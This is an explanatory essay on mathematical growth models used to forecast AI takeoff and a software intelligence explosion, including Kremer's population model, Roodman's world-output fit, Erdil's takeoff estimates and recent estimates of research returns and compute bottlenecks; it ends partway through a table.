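A budget cannot grow in proportion to the research community forever, because spending cannot exceed total income. A budget that started at 1% of world income and doubled every year would take all of it within seven years. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, has already described the current rate of progress as demanding "a potentially unsustainable pace of investment" in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

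When a budget reaches a fixed ceiling, s drops to zero and the threshold for r returns to 1. A technology with r above 1 can still reach a singularity, but one with r = 0.8 cannot. Jafari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about physical limits on power, memory and data transfer. These limits rule out a singularity if, with resources fixed, the rate of improvement rises no more than proportionally with capability. If it rises more than proportionally, capability can become infinite in their equations even with fixed resources.

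A ceiling on the budget does not necessarily prevent very rapid growth. In the example with r = 0.8 and a proportional budget, if the budget stops rising at 100 times its original size, it reaches that ceiling after 12.7 years, when the community is growing by 130% a year. The singularity disappears and the growth rate starts to fall, but the rate is still about 70% when the community has grown another tenfold, and 55% after a further tenfold increase, when the community is 10,000 times its original size.

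The limit on the budget may also change. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which people's preference for spending now over spending later normally limits investment. If returns become high enough, people save much more, and total wealth becomes the limit. In *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) describes another way saving can rise. As AI takes over tasks from workers, income shifts towards owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. Their saving lowers the return that investors require and helps to finance more AI. But this growth depends on high asset prices, and Caballero finds that it lasts only while investors collectively believe in it. A loss of confidence could therefore cut the budget long before it reaches any limit set by income.

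### Money that buys scarce people

The equations assume that twice the money buys twice the new research capacity. This is plausible for machines that factories can mass-produce, but much less so for experienced researchers, who take years to train. If companies compete for a fixed number of them, a larger budget mostly raises salaries.

Suppose that the price of new capacity rises by φ percent when the community grows by 1%, apart from any change in efficiency. The budget then buys capacity in proportion to C^(s−φ) instead of C^s, and the condition for a singularity becomes

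r > 1 − s + φ.

Scarcity (φ) offsets the investment response one for one. With r = 0.8, a singularity requires φ below 0.8 if the budget grows in proportion to the community, and below 0.3 if it grows only with the square root of the community's size. The same correction applies to machines if chips or electricity become scarce enough to raise their price.

Money can even draw people away from the research that matters most to a forecast. Spending on AI was rising in 1985, but Solomonoff complained that year that the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to narrow problems, had lured many bright graduate students away from general theory, the bottleneck in his timetable.

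## From population history to AI: the models of Kremer and Erdil

For most of history, better ways of growing food allowed more people to live, and some of those people found further improvements. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modeled this feedback and tested the model against a million years of population estimates. The AI researcher Ege Erdil later used a closely related equation to forecast how quickly AI could transform the world economy.

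Kremer treats the whole human population, L, as the research community. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use what others invent. With A as the level of technology, the model works as follows:

1. Output is A·L^α. The supply of land never changes, so α is below 1, and 1% more people raise output by only α percent.
2. Income per head is therefore A·L^(α−1). Population rises when income is above subsistence and falls when it is below, so income keeps returning to the same level. This is the assumption of Thomas Malthus.
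3. Income per head can stay constant only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, population grows three times as fast.
4. More people have more ideas, so the percentage growth rate of technology is a·L, where a is a constant.
5. The percentage growth rate of population is therefore a·L/(1 − α), which gives

dL/dt = [a/(1 − α)]·L².

This is the growth equation with n = 2, so population reaches infinity at a finite date.

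In this model, all additional output goes to supporting additional people. This is the model's investment rule, although nobody sets a research budget. The rule produces all of the acceleration, because step 4 would give ordinary exponential growth in technology if population stayed constant. Ashraf and Galor tested the rule in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. As Malthus would have expected, places with better land and technology had denser populations, but their people were not noticeably richer.

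Kremer also considers a version in which research can overlap or get harder. If the idea production function replaces step 4, the growth rate of population is proportional to L^(λ − β(1 − α)). A singularity then requires the returns to research, r, to exceed 1 − α. The condition for reinvested capital has the same form, with capital in place of people. Kremer thought a third was a generous estimate for 1 − α, so r would only have to exceed about 0.33.

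### A million years of population growth

If the simple model is right, a graph of the population growth rate against population should be a straight line through the origin. Kremer used 37 estimates of world population, from one million BC to 1980, each paired with the growth rate that followed it. Each additional billion people was associated with an additional 0.524 percentage points of annual growth, and the line passed almost exactly through the origin. The table compares this line with some of his data.

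| Starting date | Population | Growth per year on the line | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0021% | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Starting from the population of 1960, the line leads to infinity in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date of 2026.

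The early figures are very uncertain. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplied most of them, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Random errors would tend to hide the pattern, though, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast, which links small populations with rapid growth. Kremer also got a similar slope when he dropped everything before 200 BC. When he estimated from the data the power of L to which the growth rate is proportional, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the period and the weighting.

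A good fit does not show that population drove technological progress. Technology might have accelerated by itself, with population following. Kremer calculated that this would produce the same population curve if the difficulty parameter, β, were about −3, meaning that discoveries made further discoveries much easier. But then the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have raised technology's growth rate eightfold, and nothing like that happened.

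Kremer's other evidence comes from regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. Larger regions started with more people, so the model predicts that they should have been more advanced by 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and fire-making. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the probability that the four inhabited regions would fall into the predicted order by chance at 1 in 24.

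This is suggestive but weak evidence. It rests on a handful of regions, and a large land mass has other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions better than the size of the differences between them. When Kremer set the model's constant to match the Old World's population density, the model predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, against an estimated 0.36.

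Kremer combined the long-run pattern with modern growth rates to estimate the research parameters as λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r = 2. The value of r is 2% annual growth in technology divided by 1% annual growth in population. It has the same weakness as the simple growth ratio for Stockfish, and it counts everyone as a researcher. The number of actual researchers grew much faster than population in the twentieth century, so using that number instead would give a lower r.

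### Why richer people stopped having more children

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). On Kremer's line, it would have been about 4% by then.

Kremer's full model explains why income per head eventually starts to rise. Income stays constant only if population grows in step with technology, and technology grows ever faster. The necessary rate of population growth therefore rises without limit, but people can have only so many children, so population falls behind.

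At low incomes, this makes population grow faster, mainly because fewer people die young. At high incomes, it slows population growth, because parents give up more pay to spend time raising children, women have more opportunities for paid work, and parents spend more on each child's education. On the fitted line, the peak growth rate of 2.1% corresponds to a population of 4 billion, which the world reached in the mid-1970s, so the timing fits this explanation well.

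In 1993 the break was not yet obvious in the statistics. Kremer found a break at 1970 in his unweighted test, but little evidence of one when he gave longer periods more weight. He still thought the slowdown differed from earlier ones because it was caused by rising income rather than war, plague or tyranny. The decades since have confirmed this.

In the terms used for AI budgets, the investment response changed. Output continued to grow, but it no longer produced a proportional increase in population. Hyperbolic population growth ended because inventions no longer led to more inventors as they had before, even though people were still inventing things as fast as ever. Sandberg describes a suggestion by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen that families now invest more in fewer children, which could keep technology advancing even as population growth slows.

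### Roodman's fit to world output

Machines might restore the link between output and researchers, since a factory can turn money into computers without waiting for anyone to have children. This makes the history of total output more relevant to AI than the history of population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, to a version of

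dY/dt = k·Y^(1+B).

This is the growth equation again, with n = 1 + B. Roodman added a term for depreciation and another for random shocks, so that an epidemic or an early invention can affect all later growth. For the period from 10,000 BC to 2019, his preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Other choices of data gave values from 0.43 to 0.63.

Kremer's comparable exponent for population was about 1, roughly twice as high. When Roodman applied his method to population, he also got about half of Kremer's value, so most of the difference comes from the statistical method.

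In Roodman's preferred version, the median date at which world product becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes that the equation is correct, and he found several signs that it is incomplete. World product was well above the model's predictions from earlier data in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been below its predictions since 1990. The early data are also less informative than they look, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the series for world product is largely a series for population.

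The 2047 date also requires faster growth than the world has had. Without the random shocks, a singularity 28 years after 2019 and an exponent of 0.55 imply that world product was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World product had actually doubled since 2000, which means it grew by about 3.7% a year. Starting the same equation from that rate moves the singularity to about 2069.

The economic theory behind Roodman's equation assumes that fixed shares of output go to capital, people, education and technology, each of which raises output further. He doubted that these shares would stay fixed if growth became extreme. In one simulation, he also let economic activity use up natural resources. Output still began to explode, but fell to zero when the resources ran out. He concluded that the world economy is more prone to both explosive growth and collapse than standard growth theory suggests.

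### Erdil's model of AI takeoff

In a 2022 essay, Erdil applied Roodman's exponent to AI to estimate the time between the arrival of AI that can replace human researchers and a singularity in the model. In this model, f is yearly spending on improving AI and x is the yearly output of AI systems (not efficiency), both measured as fractions of current world product.

Before machines can replace researchers, only spending by people improves AI:

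dx/dt = k·f^(1+B).

Afterwards, AI output does the same work as that spending:

dx/dt = k·(x + f)^(1+B).

The exponent has no units of time, so Erdil argued that B might be the same for human civilisation and for AI, even if AI improves much faster. If all of history had run a thousand times faster, a statistician would still estimate the same B. The speed is in k, which he estimated from the AI industry of the time:

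1. He took AI revenue to be $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022. World product was about $100 trillion, so x rose by $10 billion, or 0.0001 of world product, in a year.
2. He took investment to be about $100 billion, so f was 0.001.
3. With B = 0.5, the first equation becomes 0.0001 = k·0.001^1.5, which gives k = 3.16. He rounded this to 3.

On the same scale, Roodman's value for the world economy is about 0.05, so an economy that put everything into AI would at first grow by 300% a year instead of 5%.

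If AI capable of replacing researchers arrived today and the world put its entire output into improving it, the sum of x and f would start at 1. The time to the singularity would then be 1/(B·k), or two thirds of a year, which is Erdil's figure of eight months. World product would double after about 70 days and again after another 50.

Erdil regarded this as an upper limit on the speed. Suddenly spending everything on AI would drive up the prices of chips and skilled labour, and he doubted that the world could usefully devote more than 10–20% of its output to AI. If investment starts at 10% of today's world product, the singularity takes 2.1 years. If world product first doubled two or three times, 10–20% of it would be close to today's total, and the eight-month figure would apply. He thought this might describe an arrival between 2060 and 2080.

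To get a range of outcomes, he drew the inputs at random from probability distributions. A quarter of the results were below one month, half were below three months and three quarters were below one year. When he used arrival dates from the forecasting site Metaculus, these figures rose to four months, one year and three years.

The short times to the singularity depend heavily on the size of the future economy. In the median case of Erdil's distribution, world product is 90 times today's level when the machines arrive, and about 7% of it goes to AI. If AI received 7% of today's world product instead, the singularity would take about 2.6 years rather than three months. Erdil himself noted that in his model a later arrival means a faster takeoff, because more money is available.

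### A gradual handover

AI will probably not take over research all at once. Erdil's third equation therefore gives part of the work to machines and the rest to people:

dx/dt = k·(f + x)^(ρ(1+B))·f^((1−ρ)(1+B)).

The parameter ρ rises from 0, when AI output contributes nothing to AI progress, to 1, when it can fully replace human effort. If f is constant, the exponent on x is eventually ρ(1 + B). Growth becomes hyperbolic once this exceeds 1, so the threshold is

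ρ > 1/(1 + B).

With B = 0.5, machines must reach a weight of two thirds before growth can lead to a singularity.

Erdil had too little data to estimate how ρ would change, so he ran simulations with several possible schedules. In these, world product typically grew by 30–70% in the year before the singularity, which would give a year or two of warning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed that a takeoff counts as slow if world product doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The simulations did not settle whether takeoff would be slow by this test.

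The threshold of two thirds applies only if human spending does not respond to AI's success. If f instead rises in proportion to x^σ, where σ is between 0 and 1, the total exponent for large x is (1 + B)·[ρ + (1 − ρ)·σ]. When σ is 0.5, the threshold for ρ falls from two thirds to one third. When σ is above two thirds, growth is hyperbolic even if ρ is zero and people still do all the research, because the money AI earns persuades investors to spend more.

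### Where the speed comes from

In Erdil's first equation, x grows by the same amount every year if the budget is fixed and machines contribute nothing. The equation has no separate term for better research methods, so growth can accelerate only if spending rises or AI output is reinvested. How much reinvestment accelerates growth depends on B.

With B = 0.5, doubling the yearly budget multiplies the yearly gain by 2.8. This is a strong assumption, because most models assume that λ is at most 1, in which case the gain would at most double. Roodman's exponent does not contradict those models, because when the world economy was twice as large, it also had better technology, built up by earlier generations. A company that doubles its budget overnight does not gain accumulated knowledge in this way.

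The assumption matters because Erdil estimated k when AI investment was 0.1% of world product and then applied it to an economy investing 100%. In his data, $100 billion of investment accompanied $10 billion of additional yearly revenue, or 10 cents per dollar invested. Increasing the scale a thousandfold with B = 0.5 raises this to $3.16 per dollar. The next table repeats his calculation for several values of B, refitting k to the same data each time.

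| B | k | First doubling of output | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 6.9 years | None |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 months | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 68 days | 7.6 months |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 33 days | 3.2 months |

If returns are proportional (B = 0), reinvesting everything gives steady growth of 10% a year. The investment rule alone therefore produces fairly ordinary exponential growth. The extraordinary speed comes from extrapolating increasing returns over a thousandfold rise in spending. The table also shows that k depends strongly on B. Erdil drew the two independently in his simulations, though he gave k a wide range.

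The second equation also assumes that all AI output goes back into improving AI. Erdil's limit of 10–20% reduces only the starting amount, and everything the machines produce afterwards is reinvested. If AI produced all of today's world product but only 10% of its output went into improving AI each year, growth would slow by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. The singularity would then take 21 years instead of eight months. The exponent is the same in both cases, so consuming part of the output delays the singularity but does not prevent it.

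Readers of the essay raised related doubts. One asked why Amdahl's law would not apply. Under this law, if some steps of a computation must happen in order, adding processors can speed it up only to a certain point. Erdil agreed that the law applies, but replied that engineers have often found designs that can do more work in parallel, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. He added that his k for AI was only 10 to 100 times the value for civilisation, which suggested to him that such obstacles were already slowing AI down. This second point is not very convincing, because an estimate of k from a small industry cannot reflect bottlenecks that would appear only at a thousand times the scale.

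Another reader questioned Erdil's claim that human labour was the main bottleneck in making chips, since labour accounts for only 20–30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil answered that an input's share of costs does not measure how much it limits production. In economists' standard production function, labour can keep the same share of costs while a shortage of workers stops output from growing, however cheap machines become. The reader accepted this.

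### Disputed costs and newer figures

The longest dispute in the comments was about the cost of developing a large model. Erdil had used an estimate that development costs 10 to 100 times as much as the final training run. By that estimate, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, would have cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A commenter replied that OpenAI did not have $1 billion to spend at the time, and recalled that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the total at around $20 million. The commenter said that OpenAI had trained a series of tiny models to predict how a large one would perform, and then trained the large one once. The commenter concluded that the final run made up most of the computing cost, and that a multiplier of 2 or 3 would be more reasonable.

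Erdil said he had asked many people about these estimates and nobody had told him they were wrong. He still thought $20 million sounded low. It would pay a team of 100 people for only about 120 working days, before any spending on computing power. He also argued that his equation suited the whole field better than a single model, since companies benefit from each other's work. He admitted that his totals were on the high side because they covered "AI" in a very broad sense.

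The dispute has no direct effect on k, because the $100 billion figure came from broader surveys of AI investment. But it raises the problem of what to count. The formula is

k = (yearly gain in x)/f^1.5,

so k changes with the size of the industry even if each dollar is equally productive. If investment and the yearly gain in revenue are both ten times higher, the numerator rises by a factor of 10 and the denominator by a factor of 31.6. k then falls by a factor of about 3.2, from 3.16 to 1, and the time to the singularity rises from 7.6 months to two years.

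That result is a reason to doubt the equation, since k is supposed to be constant. If revenue gains rise only in proportion to investment, the data suggest that B = 0, in which case the equation has no singularity. Investment has already risen enough for the difference to matter. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* puts corporate AI investment in 2021 at about 30 times its level eight years earlier. Over those years, annual revenue gains should have risen about 164-fold if B is 0.5, but only 30-fold if returns are proportional.

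For more recent years, individual companies' accounts are clearer than industry totals, which can easily count the same money twice. When an AI company rents computers, its spending is a cloud company's revenue, and the cloud company's chip purchases may also be counted as investment. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's revenue gain of about $9.4 billion was almost the same as the gain Erdil used for the whole industry, while its spending was about a third of the investment Erdil used.

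Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $68 billion, more than Erdil's figure for all AI software in 2022, and costs would be about $70 billion. The quarter may not be a reliable guide to the year, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth was slowing. The table assumes, as an illustration, that half of the $68 billion is less than a year old. All rows keep Erdil's $100 trillion for world product and B = 0.5.

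| Data | Investment | Yearly gain in revenue | Gain per dollar | k | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, whole industry, 2021–22 | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10 cents | 3.2 | 7.6 months |
| Ten times larger | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10 cents | 1.0 | 2 years |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | $9.4 billion | 28 cents | 15 | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | $70 billion | $34 billion | 48 cents | 18 | 6 weeks |

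The newer figures imply a much faster takeoff if taken literally, but part of the rise in k comes from measuring one company at a time. If Erdil's $100 billion industry were split into ten identical companies, each would have a k of 10, even though nothing else had changed. OpenAI's k is 4.7 times Erdil's. A factor of 1.7 comes from OpenAI's smaller size, and the remaining factor of 2.8 reflects a larger gain in revenue per dollar.

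Even that 2.8 is hard to interpret as faster technical progress. Revenue depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt a product, as well as what the product can do. It can rise sharply after a small improvement that makes a model reliable enough to sell, or stay low while a company gives its best model away. Some of OpenAI's gain in 2025 came from research it had paid for in earlier years, and some may have come at the expense of its competitors. The $34 billion investment figure includes the cost of serving customers, so OpenAI spent less than that on improving its models. A narrower measure of investment would make k higher still.

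The gain per dollar does not depend on the choice of B. If returns to spending are proportional and OpenAI's gain of 28 cents per dollar held for the whole field, reinvesting all AI output would make that output grow by about 28% a year, doubling every two and a half years without a singularity.

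## Models with no new money: automated researchers on fixed computing power

In Erdil's model, AI output pays for more AI. In other models, an AI company gets no new money. It keeps the chips and human staff it already has, and its research community grows only because better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether automating AI research could cause a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone. "Software" covers everything except the chips: the neural network's design, the training methods, the data and the tools built around the finished model. Forethought expects companies to keep buying chips, but it studies fixed hardware because software can improve without new factories,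 which could make this an especially fast route to very powerful AI.

With spending fixed, the investment response is zero. Any acceleration in the equations has to come from the productivity of research.

### The condition for an explosion

Suppose that machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, K, so that C = K·x. The idea production function becomes

dx/dt = a·K^λ·x^(1+λ−β).

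This is Epoch AI's case of fixed computing power, in which growth is hyperbolic only if r exceeds 1. Having ten times as many chips would make progress 10^λ times as fast at any given level of efficiency, but it wouldn't change this condition.

Solomonoff's fixed budget leads to the same threshold, but growth above it is slower. In his model, better technology helps only new machines because each machine keeps its original capacity, whereas new software can improve every chip at once. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the exponent for x is 2 with fixed computing power and 1.5 in his model.

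Forethought illustrates the threshold with machine researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single researcher needs two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Research gets harder in both cases. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles each time.

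This example assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1). In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, and λ affects how quickly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a median of 0.3 in place of λ, to allow for overlapping work and for the experiments that researchers need. The table compares the two values, starting from a doubling time of one month.

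| r | Ten doublings, λ = 1 | Singularity, λ = 1 | Ten doublings, λ = 0.3 | Singularity, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54 months | None | 15 months | None |
| 0.83 | 21 months | None | 12 months | None |
| 1 | 10 months | None | 10 months | None |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months | 8.6 months | 29 months |
| 1.89 | 3.5 months | 3.6 months | 6.7 months | 10.7 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With λ = 0.3, this takes about 12 months if r is 0.83 and about 9 months if r is 1.2. The two values of r lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but their outcomes differ greatly only much later.

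### How researchers estimate r

The idea production function also describes human researchers, so economists can estimate r before research is automated. When growth is steady, C^λ and x^β must grow at the same rate, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI gives their estimate of r as 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which does not rule out a value slightly above 1.

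For other kinds of software, they had only one data point per field, consisting of an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing on the subject. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. For comparison, their estimate for the whole US economy was about 0.25.

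The condition r > 1 concerns the computing power needed to run a machine researcher, but the image-recognition data measure the computing power needed to train a model. Davidson and Houlden think that converting from training efficiency to running efficiency could halve r. If researchers make a model half the size without loss of performance, running it takes half as much computing power. Training it takes only a quarter as much, because each example takes half the computing power and the smaller model needs half as many examples. Training efficiency can therefore rise twice as fast as running efficiency.

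In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill obtained values of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for image recognition, both higher than the chess estimate, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. They also warned that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. For example, it is hard to decide whose effort to count, because a company's staff numbers leave out the ideas it takes from universities and competitors, and a count of papers on one subject leaves out discoveries from neighbouring fields.

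Forethought estimated that r for AI software was between 1 and 4. It relied partly on a broad survey of algorithms, in which the median rate of improvement was 28% a year for problems with large datasets. Dividing this by the growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year, gives r = 4. Forethought also allowed for new abilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture. Because the estimate was for a period when computing power was growing, Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

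| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Several fields, growing hardware | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Several fields, fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 |
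| Davidson and Houlden | Adjusted from image recognition, fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The ranges for chess, language models and image recognition are statistical intervals. The others are judgements.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden started from the image-recognition estimate and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
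| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments almost triple the estimate, and the downward ones then remove about 70% of the result, so the final figure is close to the initial one. Most of the adjustments are educated guesses. For example, the one for the fixed scale of hardware multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how long image-recognition efficiency took to double (nine months and sixteen months).

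They then assumed that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, and is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale. Their probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate follows from this assumption, because acceleration requires r to be above 1, and 58% of the distribution is.

Their simulations add two things to the basic equation. First, progress jumps when machines replace the human staff, because each person is replaced by 30 machine researchers of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. Software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Second, r declines as software approaches its limits, eventually reaching zero.

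In 57% of the simulations, AI made at least three years of progress at recent rates within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. Much of this comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold increase in the speed of software progress produces four years of overall progress in one year, even without further acceleration. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limits, and progress slows from then on.

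### Do experiments hold machine researchers back?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Past estimates of r come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from spending on chips. Any such effect remains in the estimates even when the equations hold investment fixed.

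How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

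Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion in each case, with computing power for experiments held fixed:

- If the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of thinking in research. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, the threshold is 2. Davidson and Houlden assume this case but include the weight in their definition of r, so their threshold stays at 1.
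- If it is below 1, the fixed experiments put a ceiling on research effort, however many machine researchers there are. An explosion then requires a negative β, which means that discoveries make further discoveries easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

Even with fixed computing power, the limit on how much AI researchers can speed up software progress can be high. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed it up about 30-fold if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power were about 0.83. If software efficiency had been doubling every six months, it would at first double every six days. But the limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.5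 and labour and computing power began with equal weight, unlimited AI labour would only double research effort.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that companies used about six times as much computing power per employee when wages doubled relative to the price of computing. An elasticity that high makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes.

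Researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

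The results disagree because the two measures imply opposite changes in price. If the price of a unit of computing power halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it, an experiment on the scale of those models costs five times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If its price was falling, they were buying much more of it as it got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace other research inputs, but if its price was rising, they were paying more because they could not easily do without it.

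Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu lacked direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that companies always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. When the statistical analysis also holds training computing fixed, research computing cannot vary, and only the number of employees can respond to prices. The estimate near zero may therefore be weak evidence of how researchers use experiments.

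Calculating the price of computing differently lowers the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, although the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the estimate.

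Forethought notes that more efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If efficiency gains multiply experiments and machine researchers by the same factor, research effort grows by that factor too, whatever the elasticity of substitution, and the condition is again r > 1. But if developers use every efficiency gain to make their largest models more powerful, the number of experiments at the scale of those models does not rise.

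Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate from them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Extrapolation may not work for the most valuable discoveries. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

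### Many weak researchers and one excellent one

The condition r > 1 treats researchers as interchangeable. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this has implausible implications. Under the usual formula, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace an excellent one.

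He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks are complements, so slow work on some of them holds up the rest.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster but people still have to do the others. The most that unlimited AI labour can do is to multiply the research capacity of the human staff by

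h^(−1/(1−q)),

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and q is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses q = 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times the original capacity. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. The human share has to keep shrinking for this limit to keep rising.

If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Its total research capacity cannot exceed its human staff plus the machine researchers its chips can run, and neither number is growing.

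An explosion therefore requires two ratios to be above 1. The first, *efficiency returns*, is the familiar r. The second, *capability returns*, is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In Tadepalli's model, the lower ratio determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

#### Efficiency: 1.07

He estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and that research staff at leading AI companies grew 2.4-fold. The formula uses the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 and 0.86, which give efficiency returns of 1.07.

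The growth in efficiency is a weighted average of four measured rates. Half the weight goes to the rate of fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The other half is split equally among three measures of training efficiency. Dividing each rate by the same growth in staff shows how much the four differ.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year (log scale) | Implied r |
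|---|---|---|
| Running language models on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1.07 |
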